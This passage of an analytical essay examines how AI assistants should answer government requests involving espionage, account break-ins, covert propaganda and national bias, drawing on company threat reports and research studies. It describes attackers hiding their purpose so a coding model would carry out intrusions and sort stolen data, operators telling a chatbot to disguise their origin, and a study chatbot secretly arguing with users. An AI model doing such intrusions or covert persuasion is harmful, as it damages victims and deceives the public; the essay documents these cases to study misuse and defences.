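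That is reasonable for one page, but not for an intelligence service that has stolen a thousand mailboxes and doesn't yet know what is in them. Sorting the material may be the most valuable help an assistant can give it. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers already use AI platforms to analyse stolen information. OpenAI says it may add precautions against misuse, and the word "limited" gives the model some room to refuse, but the rule would be safer with an explicit exception for material the user appears to have stolen.

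The last variant is a request to break into the delegates' accounts, which the assistant should refuse. The method depends on secrecy and bypasses a barrier the delegates deliberately put up. An intruder can also take far more than anyone intended, including messages from relatives and constituents who have no connection to fishing.

| Request | Serve any lawful aim | Weigh everyone's interests equally | Serve the user within limits | OpenAI's 2025 rules |
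|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers, speeches, past concessions | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Debts and marriages | Help if the records are lawful to use | Probably refuse, apart from conflicts of interest | Include declared interests only | Mostly refuse |
| Medical data | Depends on privacy law | Refuse in all but extreme cases | Refuse | Refuse to supply it, but may summarise a file the user provides |
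| Entry into accounts | Help if home law authorises it | Refuse in all but extreme cases | Refuse | Refuse |

An intelligence agency may have negotiated different terms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes a clause that lets Anthropic tailor restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. The agency's mission and legal authority both come from its own state, so a foreign delegate's privacy would depend on Anthropic's judgment.

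### The law on spying

Most countries treat foreign spying as a serious crime but authorise their own services to spy on others. No general treaty permits or forbids espionage in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cyber espionage by states does not in itself break international law, though the method used may. States disagree about whether merely breaking into a computer on another country's territory violates its sovereignty.

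Diplomats have stronger protection. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), an embassy's archives and official correspondence are inviolable, and an embassy may learn about its host country only by lawful means. A visiting fishing delegation has weaker treaty protection, because relatively few states have joined the separate convention on special missions.

A dispute between Australia and Timor-Leste shows how little this may help a poor country. Timor-Leste alleged that Australian agents had bugged its government offices in 2004, while the two countries were negotiating over oil and gas under the sea between them. In 2013, Australian officers seized documents from a lawyer acting for Timor-Leste. The next year, the International Court of Justice ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its legal advisers. Australia later returned the documents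 and Timor-Leste dropped the case, so the court never ruled whether such spying is lawful.

Theft of business secrets has clearer rules. WTO members must give legal protection to undisclosed commercial information, and stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government has been a federal crime in the United States since 1996. In 2015, the United States and China each promised not to support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The United States holds that states may spy to protect national security but not to help companies. Fishing rights fall between the two, because a state negotiates them but a fleet makes money from them.

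An assistant can't resolve any of this during a conversation, but it doesn't have to, because the case against breaking into a delegate's email is much the same whether or not international law forbids it.

### What state-linked users have done

AI companies have published several accounts of espionage carried out with their own services. The best known is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty targets worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

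People chose the targets, and Claude did 80–90% of the work. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators had to make perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

The attackers had hidden their purpose from the model, so its training to refuse such work didn't stop them. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic notified victims, worked with the authorities, and stopped the campaign by banning accounts, but the attackers had already taken some of the data.

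Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another operation, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links it to a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). The operators took messages from former senior Ukrainian officials and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built. Their interest in drones had an obvious military purpose, but in stealing the kit they also took a company's trade secrets.

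The same operators took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Hardly any of the people in those records could have interested Russia as targets. They are an extreme example of non-users, with no way to know that an AI model had helped take their details and no practical way to undo the theft.

Anthropic also banned a Chinese-speaking group that had targeted about fifty organisations and included two undergraduates. The group ran thirteen AI agents that collected public material such as military doctrine and American contract notices. Embassies and newspapers read published documents every day, so an assistant that helps with open sources can't treat this part of the group's work as wrong merely because the readers are Chinese. The group also stole personal records from a Southeast Asian government agency, which alone would have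 justified the ban.

The real case closest to the fishing profile is "Silver Lining Playbook", an operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Users who probably worked from mainland China asked ChatGPT where American federal offices were and what certain Voice of America hosts had covered. ChatGPT answered from public sources. The users also gave it screenshots of one person's LinkedIn profile and had it write a flattering email based on them. The email was one of a series offering officials and analysts paid consulting work. OpenAI later inferred that the users may have been trying to recruit informants, based on the pattern of activity, which included a consulting firm that appeared to be fake. It banned the accounts and found no evidence that anyone had replied.

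North Korean hackers used Google's Gemini to profile valuable targets from open sources and map technical jobs at defence and cybersecurity companies, according to a passage from Google in Security Affairs' *Google*. They usually pose as recruiters.

Intelligence operations can also have commercial targets. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts that used ChatGPT to support phishing and whose activity fitted Chinese intelligence requirements. According to Expert Insights' *OpenAI*, the security firm Proofpoint had earlier reported that tools apparently from the same campaign were used against Taiwan's semiconductor industry.

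These accounts show what can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Martin points out that Anthropic gives no overall figures for misuse. The operations described here are linked to China, Russia and North Korea. An American agency that uses the same models for intelligence work does so under contract, and the company doesn't consider that misuse. Threat reports therefore leave such work out, and a reader who relied on them alone would conclude that only America's rivals use AI to spy.

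### Choosing between help and refusal

The assistant should help fully with the price study and the delegates' public records. It should refuse the requests involving the food shortage, the medical data and the break-in. For requests that fall between these, it can help while stating the harm to outsiders, or do only part of the task.

If a ministry had overlooked factory closures, a sentence about them could lead it to phase in the duty. But an official who wants foreign suppliers to pay would welcome a note that they will pay 75% of the duty.

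Partial help suits a task that has a legitimate part worth doing alone, such as summarizing a delegate's professional record without her debts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that users whose language suggested links to China's public security system asked ChatGPT to design a system that would monitor "key persons" online and collect their posts. The model wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it. Although this withheld the most sensitive part, a refusal would have been better, because the users had already said what the system was for and a surveillance system also needs storage.

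The assistant should also say what it has left out. If it quietly wrote a weaker tariff schedule, it would deceive the official, who would rely on work that the assistant knew was worse than it looked. Nobody could check whether the assistant was protecting the growers or just doing a bad job.

### When a warning becomes a lecture

Users reasonably dislike being told off by software. The official may know far more about cocoa than the assistant does, and a paragraph criticising protectionism would add nothing. It may even do harm, since people who are lectured in every answer learn to skip the warnings. OpenAI recognises the problem, and its 2025 rules let the model suggest alternatives "gently and non-judgmentally" when a request touches on dangerous information.

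Whether the assistant informs or moralises depends mostly on how it writes. "This duty would probably close most of the exporter's processing plants, which employ about 40,000 people" is a forecast, and it belongs in a policy memo for the same reason that the effect on chocolate prices does. "You should consider whether this is fair to vulnerable communities" gives the official no information. If the assistant states the harm once, in specific terms and alongside the other effects, and doesn't repeat it in later drafts, the official would find it hard to call that a lecture.

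An assistant can show bias even in a plain forecast through what it mentions and what it leaves out. If it reports foreign job losses when a Ghanaian official asks about a tariff but omits them for an American official, it is holding Ghana to a stricter standard. It should use the same threshold for mentioning foreign losses in both cases.

The assistant can reasonably mention foreigners' losses even when the user hasn't asked about them, though some people will disagree. An economist who left those losses out would also be making a choice, and an official who doesn't want the sentence about them can easily delete it.

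### Whether refusing makes a difference

A government that can't get help from one model may turn to another. OpenAI reports that its model refused to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and that Chinese law enforcement apparently went ahead without its help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already described a growing number of threat actors who seemed to use several models. If refusals only send such users elsewhere, they may seem to inconvenience honest people without preventing harm.

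The argument that refusing does little good when other models would answer is weaker than it looks, because honest users can turn to those models too. Suppose 1 in 100 people who send a certain request mean harm, each of them would do 500 units of damage with the answer, and each honest sender would gain 2 units of benefit from it. For every hundred senders, answering brings 198 units of benefit and 500 of damage, so the assistant should refuse. If nine in ten senders of both kinds could get the same answer from another model, refusing would prevent only 50 units of damage, but honest users would lose only 19.8 units of benefit. Both figures fall by the same proportion, so refusing is still the better choice.

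The objection succeeds if harmful users can find substitutes much more easily than honest ones. If nine in ten harmful users would get the answer elsewhere but only half of the honest ones would, refusing prevents 50 units of damage and loses 99 units of benefit. This could well be true of some requests, because an intelligence service has the staff and money to try other models, while a journalist profiling the same five delegates may not. That is a good reason to answer questions about public records generously.

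There are signs that models aren't interchangeable for more harmful work, since people don't usually go to great trouble for something they can easily get elsewhere. The operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report got around a ban on users in China to reach ChatGPT, although China has its own capable models. OpenAI doesn't know why. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

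A refusal can also slow a project down or make it more expensive, and the company may learn about the project from the request. OpenAI learned about the plan against Japan's prime minister because someone had asked ChatGPT to help with it.

The calculation matters less for the worst requests. Applbaum considers "somebody else would do it anyway" a poor excuse, and it can't justify helping to plan a famine. The growers' case is less clear. A ministry that wants a harsh tariff will get one with or without an assistant, so a gentler draft that the official might use would probably help the growers more than a flat refusal.

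## How should it handle propaganda requests?

Unlike a tariff, which works whether or not foreigners accept the arguments for it, the contractor's several hundred posts work only if voters abroad take them seriously. The assistant therefore has to look at how the posts would win those voters over.

Governments try to persuade foreigners all the time, and most of this is legitimate. A foreign minister who gives a speech in another country's capital is advocating openly. A ministry's booklet on a border dispute may leave out every fact that helps the other side, but readers can see the ministry's name on the cover and allow for the bias. A covert influence operation hides its source, so readers don't know whose bias to allow for.

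### Why the method matters more than the message

An assistant couldn't sensibly refuse every message that favours a country, since embassies write such messages as a routine part of their work. If it judged messages by which country they favoured, it would have to decide which country deserved to win the argument. It can more easily check whether a request involves hidden authorship, false identities, large-scale distribution or targeting of particular audiences.

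Hiding who wrote an article takes away a reason for readers to doubt it. Someone reading an article that praises a trade deal will look harder for the other side's case if they know a trade ministry wrote it.

False identities also mislead people about what the public thinks. Ten posts by ten invented nurses suggest that nurses support a candidate, which may be untrue even if every argument in the posts is sound. In a campaign that OpenAI reported in June 2026, users who were probably in China posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Their posts linked to real news stories, and plenty of Americans share the complaint. A consumer group could have published much the same material under its own name. OpenAI depends on data centres, so a rule against the message, rather than the false identities, would have let it suppress criticism of its own business.

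Scale and targeting are often harmless. A public broadcaster reaches millions of people, and a leaflet in Somali targets Somali speakers. But both can make it harder to respond to an author who is hidden. Scale lets one contractor pose as many people, and targeting lets the contractor promise different things to pensioners and students without either group finding out.

### What the companies' rules cover

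OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban deceit, impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying, "foreign or domestic election interference" and efforts to discourage people from voting. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A politician can get help with a speech that a person will deliver. A campaign can't generate social media posts or tailored emails, even if someone reviews each one, and it can't run a public chatbot. These limits apply to honest campaigns too, because OpenAI wants to give society more time to adapt to AI.

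Anthropic's *Usage Policy* focuses on deception. It bans fake personas that mislead people about who is speaking or how many people hold a view. It also bans hiding who sponsors material meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers", and planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to find. According to Neowin, Anthropic replaced its blanket bans on political content in 2025 with narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses. A truthful, openly sponsored mass mailing for a candidate would therefore break OpenAI's rules but apparently not Anthropic's.

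The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy is closer to Anthropic's approach. When the purpose is to deceive, it bars undisclosed impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off generated content as purely human work. Its list is much shorter than Anthropic's and has no separate item on concealed sponsorship.

A lot of state propaganda falls outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning because it doesn't mention a candidate or a ballot. OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025), for example, describes accounts from China that generated posts about Vietnam's alleged environmental damage in the South China Sea. OpenAI can act against such posts under its general ban on manipulation and deceit, but Anthropic's rule on sponsorship covers them more directly.

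### Do the rules bind friendly governments?

None of these rules exempts a company's home country or its allies, and OpenAI has enforced its rules against users in countries friendly to the United States. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) describes action against STOIC, an Israeli company that ran covert campaigns around the world, as well as against Russian and Iranian operations. OpenAI's June 2025 report includes comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines.

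But STOIC was a private company, whereas a friendly government can ask for an exception, and the published rules don't clearly exclude one for propaganda. OpenAI may relax some restrictions for approved partners. It names several limits that national security customers must still respect, including human judgment in high-stakes decisions and a ban on mass domestic surveillance. A ban on covert influence abroad isn't among them, though the Model Spec's red line on manipulation should still apply. Anthropic requires adequate safeguards in its government contracts but doesn't list which bans those contracts must keep. Its 2024 exceptions did keep the ban on disinformation campaigns. Each company could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that rules out covert influence operations for every government.

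The companies' investigations may also be less even-handed than their rules. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes the company's task as disrupting "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". An investigator with that task is less likely to find a campaign run by the American or French government.

### Four versions of the contractor's request

Suppose the contractor still wants to reach voters in the other country, but the request takes one of four forms.

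| Request | OpenAI's usage rules | Anthropic's usage rules | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An op-ed signed by the ambassador | Probably allowed, unless it amounts to election interference | Allowed if accurate | Help |
| A public-health message, translated and carrying the ministry's name | Allowed | Allowed if accurate | Help |
| Several hundred unsigned posts for a candidate | Banned as campaigning at scale | Banned because they conceal the sponsor | Refuse, and offer to draft a signed statement |
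| A network of invented citizens | Banned | Banned | Refuse, including the support work |

The assistant can make the ambassador's op-ed as persuasive as the facts allow. If the draft endorses a candidate, the assistant should mention that local law may forbid the endorsement and that voters may resent it.

The health message is even easier to justify, because advice on avoiding cholera helps the people who read it. It is harder to justify if the ministry wants to leave its name off because people across the border distrust the ministry. They might then follow the advice, but if they later found out who had sent it, they could come to doubt sound medical advice from anyone. The assistant could suggest asking the neighbour's health service to issue the message.

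Unsigned posts are the hardest to judge because anonymous political speech has legitimate uses. A dissident may leave her name off a pamphlet because the government could jail her, whereas a state that hides its authorship from foreign voters is usually trying to avoid criticism. An assistant asked for a single unsigned post can't tell these cases apart and should normally help. When a contractor orders several hundred posts for use abroad, the likely purpose is much clearer.

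In the case of the invented citizens, the assistant should also refuse work that supports the deception, such as writing life stories for the accounts or code to log in to all of them. Some of this work looks innocent on its own. The operators described in OpenAI's June 2026 report had ChatGPT extract usernames and format worksheets, and no assistant could refuse every task of that kind.

### What state-linked users asked for

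OpenAI rates the impact of many influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 3 covers activity that spreads across several platforms, and category 4 includes material that reaches mainstream media. The table gives five cases, four from OpenAI's February and June 2026 reports and one from its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Operation and likely origin | What users asked for | Reported refusal | Measured reach |
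|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Japan's Sanae Takaichi, China | A plan to discredit her | Refused to advise on the plan | At most 108 views for a meme on one site; single-digit views for videos |
| "No Bell", Russia | Articles and posts on African politics | None | Low category 4; African news sites ran articles under an invented academic's name |
| "Fish Food", Russia | Batches of comments, and proposals for interference in Africa | None | High category 3; one post had over 150,000 views |
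| "Data Center Bandwagon", China | Posts in the voices of Americans, and insults aimed at a dissident | Refused the insults | Little engagement from real users |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | None | Low category 3; Telegram channels had roughly 10,000–20,000 followers each |

The 2025 cases were similar. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes content aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom that apparently came from a marketing company in Russia. The people who made it also used other companies' AI tools to make videos.

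In most of these cases, ChatGPT wrote what the users wanted, and OpenAI later banned their accounts. A request for a single comment about electricity prices gives a model no reason to refuse. But some users revealed what they were doing. The operators promoting the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. A "Fish Food" user got seven posts from one prompt, and six of them appeared on six different accounts. When a user asks for a batch of comments in different voices and tells the model to hide where they come from, the model could treat that as a reason to refuse.

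Researchers disagree somewhat about how much to rely on banning accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had given deception a lower priority in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called this a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher thought terms of service could deal with the problem, since persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is released. The documented cases mostly support the researcher, because the deception usually lay in how people used the text.

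Whether a post spreads seems to depend on the account's existing followers, not on the use of AI. The most popular of the six "Fish Food" posts came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The reach of the contractor's posts would likewise depend on who already followed the accounts.

View counts can miss some of the harm. The people behind the Takaichi campaign wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign. The same Chinese programme reportedly employed hundreds of people and published personal details of more than 20 dissidents to frighten them. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that counting likes and retweets misses the point of such operations, because a threat can succeed even if only its target sees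 it.

### How well AI persuades people

These campaigns mostly used AI to write short posts, but AI is much more persuasive in a long conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how much further AI moved their ratings than each group of human persuaders did.

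| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online recruits | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. After about eight more hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

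In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence and canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were very bad at noticing a persuader's false claims.

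When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot built for the study for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some of them to a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the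 policy.

The researchers estimated that eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was barely detectable, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

One reason is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up the policy. It mentioned the policy in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. When it mentioned the policy, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing probably widened the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but measured the covert chatbot's effect when many of its remarks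 were weeks old.

Users also noticed something. Those with the covert version rated it slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

### Should rules focus on secrecy?

The open conversation worked much better than the covert one, but this doesn't show that companies are banning the wrong thing. Velez and colleagues compared brief remarks with a sustained argument, and didn't test whether hiding the sponsor made a difference. An AI posing as a citizen could argue privately with a voter for fifteen minutes, combining a false identity with the more persuasive format. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations already use AI for two-way conversations.

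A small effect can also matter if enough people are exposed to it. If 21% of 1,000 people change sides after an open conversation, that is 210 people, while a covert campaign that sways 1% of a million people reaches 10,000. The 1% figure is uncertain, and few campaigns would get such steady exposure, but the comparison shows why companies should limit scale as well as secrecy.

The case for banning false identities doesn't depend on whether they work. The contractor would wrong foreign voters by posing as their neighbours even if the posts changed nobody's vote.

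The experiments show that disclosure isn't enough. Suppose the contractor's government openly ran a chatbot that argued with foreign voters about their election. Users would know who ran it, but most couldn't tell which of its dozens of claims were false. OpenAI's rules would forbid the chatbot if it supported a candidate or party. Anthropic's rules would apparently allow it as long as it was truthful and disclosed that it was an AI. OpenAI's approach seems safer for foreign elections, since a rich government could afford far more of these conversations than a small country's parties could. For other signed advocacy, the assistant should write a one-sided case if asked but leave out claims it has good reason to think are false.

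### Do democracies need covert tools?

OpenAI argues in its announcement on national security partnerships that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people and respond to emerging threats. Someone could extend this argument to covert propaganda, though the announcement doesn't defend it. Hostile governments run large propaganda operations and can use open models that no American company controls. If American assistants refuse this work, democracies may lose a capability that their opponents keep. By the earlier arithmetic, a government that cared only about its own people would want the assistant's help once its rival was likely enough to act without the assistant.

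A covert campaign may gain its sponsor much less than the 3 units assumed above, because the documented campaigns mostly reached few people and open argument persuades people better than hidden remarks do. A democracy also has better ways to defend itself that don't require deceiving anyone. An assistant can help it trace fake accounts, translate hostile material and publish a signed rebuttal within the hour.

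Covert campaigns by democracies can also harm people who aren't their enemies. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines in 2020 and 2021. Sinovac was the first COVID-19 vaccine available there. The campaign was meant to counter China's influence, but it put Filipinos who were deciding whether to get vaccinated at risk. American voters couldn't hold their government to account for a campaign they didn't know about, and Filipinos couldn't vote that government out.

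The objection is strongest where a hostile government censors its own people. A signed foreign article might never reach them, and being caught reading it could be dangerous. An assistant can help a broadcaster get past the censor and hide its readers' identities from the police without deceiving those readers about the source, because the broadcaster still uses its own name.

A government fighting off an invasion might have a good reason to deceive the invader's soldiers, but any government could claim to have one, and an assistant usually can't check whether it does. Fake accounts aimed at a civilian public are so easy to misuse that the assistant should refuse to create them for democracies and dictatorships alike.

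## Do current models favour some countries?

An assistant that refused to create fake accounts for any government, democratic or not, would treat countries equally in one respect. Researchers have tested whether models treat countries equally in other respects, and most have found some bias. But the favoured country changes from test to test, partly because the tests measure different things. Most of the results also come from models released before 2026 and are out of date. The largest test of 2026 models found small differences, and the clearest was that models protected Americans less than other people.

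### Four kinds of favouritism

The cocoa dispute shows four ways a model could favour a country.

- It could give a slanted account of events, for example by telling the history of the cocoa trade as the importing country's newspapers would.
- It could place unequal value on lives, so that ten deaths in one country mattered less than ten in the other.
- It could give unequal help to users, drafting a tariff for the importing country's official but refusing the exporter's.
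- It could show unequal care for those harmed, mentioning lost jobs when the workers are French but not when they are Ghanaian.

A model can have one of these biases without the others. It might repeat China's version of a border clash but help an Indian official as readily as a Chinese one. A model that gives unequal help fails to serve its users equally, whereas one that shows unequal care or values lives unequally fails to be impartial toward non-users. A slanted account can mislead any user, including one from the country it favours.

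### Slanted accounts of events

For *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, including the First Opium War and the Korean War. Two accounts followed each description, each from the viewpoint of a different country (the United States, Britain, China or the Soviet Union). A model could choose either account, call both wrong or misleading, or call them equally correct.

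The table shows the results for events involving the United States and China. There were only 14 of these, and each model answered three times about each one.

| Model and its country | Chose American account | Chose Chinese account | Both wrong | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, US | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, US | 28.6% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, China | 31.0% | 21.4% | 9.5% | 38.1% |
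| GigaChat-Max, Russia | 71.4% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |

These models didn't simply side with their makers' countries. GigaChat-Max also chose the American account over the Soviet one 64% of the time.

Choosing one side's account isn't always bias, since that account may be more accurate. Salnikov and colleagues had no independent standard for judging which account was right. They also used language models to draft some of the accounts before revising them, so the tested models could have chosen an American account because it was better written.

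When the models were told which country's account each one was, GigaChat-Max chose the American account in 14.3% of cases, down from 71.4%, and called the two equally correct in 61.9%. GPT-4o-mini still chose the American account in 71.4% of cases.

Then they swapped the labels, so that the American account appeared as China's and the Chinese one as America's. A model loyal to a country's name should have followed the label, but three of the four models became much more likely to call both accounts wrong. Llama 4 Maverick did so 76.2% of the time, up from 26.2% with the correct labels. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models may have been confused. But "both wrong" could also be a sensible answer, because a text that credits China with America's position is misleading.

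Adding a sentence that told the models to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes had little effect. GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American account rose slightly, to 83.3%, and GigaChat-Max's fell to 66.7%. But when told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models chose the Chinese account at least 92.9% of the time. An operator could therefore reverse GPT-4o-mini's slant with one line in a system prompt.

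The US government has concentrated on Chinese models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures how often a model's answers agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models tested. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models.

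CAISI used a larger set of questions to test Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The same question about Taiwan could therefore get different answers in Chinese and Spanish.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result. When NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, announced the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His comments don't make the figures wrong, but the measure counts only Chinese talking points. A model that repeated every claim the US State Department made could get a perfect score, so the measure can detect a Chinese slant but can't show whether American models have an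 equally strong American one.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked a range of models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then compared the moral judgments in the answers. The judgments varied with the region a model came from and the language it answered in. Buyl and colleagues concluded that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creator's worldview.

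In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two standard questionnaires about values and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Every model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

Both findings can be true, because the questionnaires cover general values, while Buyl and colleagues asked about politicians. A Chinese model could answer questions about family and fairness as an American would and still describe a dissident as Beijing does. So a test of a model's general values can't show whether it would describe a trade dispute fairly.

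Which countries models favour depends a lot on the question. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models*, an audit published in 2026, models associated Western industrial countries with credibility and resilience. But when asked about breaches of international law, they were harsher on dominant powers, whether Western or not.

### Unequal value placed on lives

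The best-known result about lives comes from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made it choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 10 lives in the United States or 10 in Nigeria. From thousands of choices they estimated each outcome's utility, a number that is higher the more strongly the model prefers that outcome. For each country they then fitted the curve

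*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* are constants that can differ between countries. The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's utility for one Japanese life was roughly equal to its utility for 10 American lives. This rate would follow if the utility of *N* lives were *a* ln *N* + *b*, with *a* equal to 1 for both countries and *b* 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life would then have the same utility as *N* American lives when ln *N* = 2.3, which makes *N* about 10. GPT-4o's utilities were also lower for American lives than for Chinese ones, and lower for Chinese lives than for Pakistani ones. The researchers note that the model's answers may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

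An exchange rate can make a weak preference look strong. If GPT-4o's preferences depended little on how many people an outcome saved, *a* would be small. With *a* at 0.2 for both countries, a gap in *b* of only 0.46 would also produce a rate of ten to one, because 0.46 / 0.2 = 2.3. The high rate might then mainly show that the model responds poorly to the number of people saved.

The lack of a neutral answer is a bigger problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. The model again preferred some nationalities to others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but on a five-point scale it chose the midpoint, "No preference", in every comparison. They argue that forcing a choice can create the preferences it seems to measure.

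GPT-4o might still treat people unequally despite its neutral answers, because training may have taught it to say that all lives matter equally without changing how it would rank villages for a food delivery. If an assistant has to put one village first, even a slight tendency that only breaks ties can decide who gets food. But in most conversations an assistant can treat two groups as equal, so the scale with a midpoint is closer to normal use.

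The question can also convey information beyond the number of lives. News that ten patients in a poor country had survived a terminal illness might suggest that its hospitals had improved, and a model could prefer that news without valuing the patients more. Rewording the question greatly weakened GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities.

Repeats on newer models have mostly measured something else. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, published by Arctotherium in late 2025, used a similar method mainly to compare races and sexes. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its country comparisons measure which of two countries a model would rather see gain influence and which it trusts more to be a force for good. These results don't show how a model values people's lives, since it could trust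 Norway more than Iran and still value a Norwegian's life and an Iranian's equally.

The dashboard's method also relies on forced choices. It presents every pair in both orders, which cancels out any bias towards the first option, but it leaves refusals out of the scores. If a model declined to choose between most pairs of countries, its ranking would come from the few pairs it answered, and a reader could wrongly conclude that a mostly neutral model favours some countries.

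### Unequal help and unequal care

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, respond to people who want more power or want someone else to have less. It defines power as the capacity to get the outcomes one wants, so the requests concern things like jobs, money, legal rights and public attention.

In some requests the user gains power and nobody loses any. In others another party loses power, either to the user or with no gain to the user. Control requests shift no power, but a cautious model might refuse them for other reasons, such as dark themes in a story.

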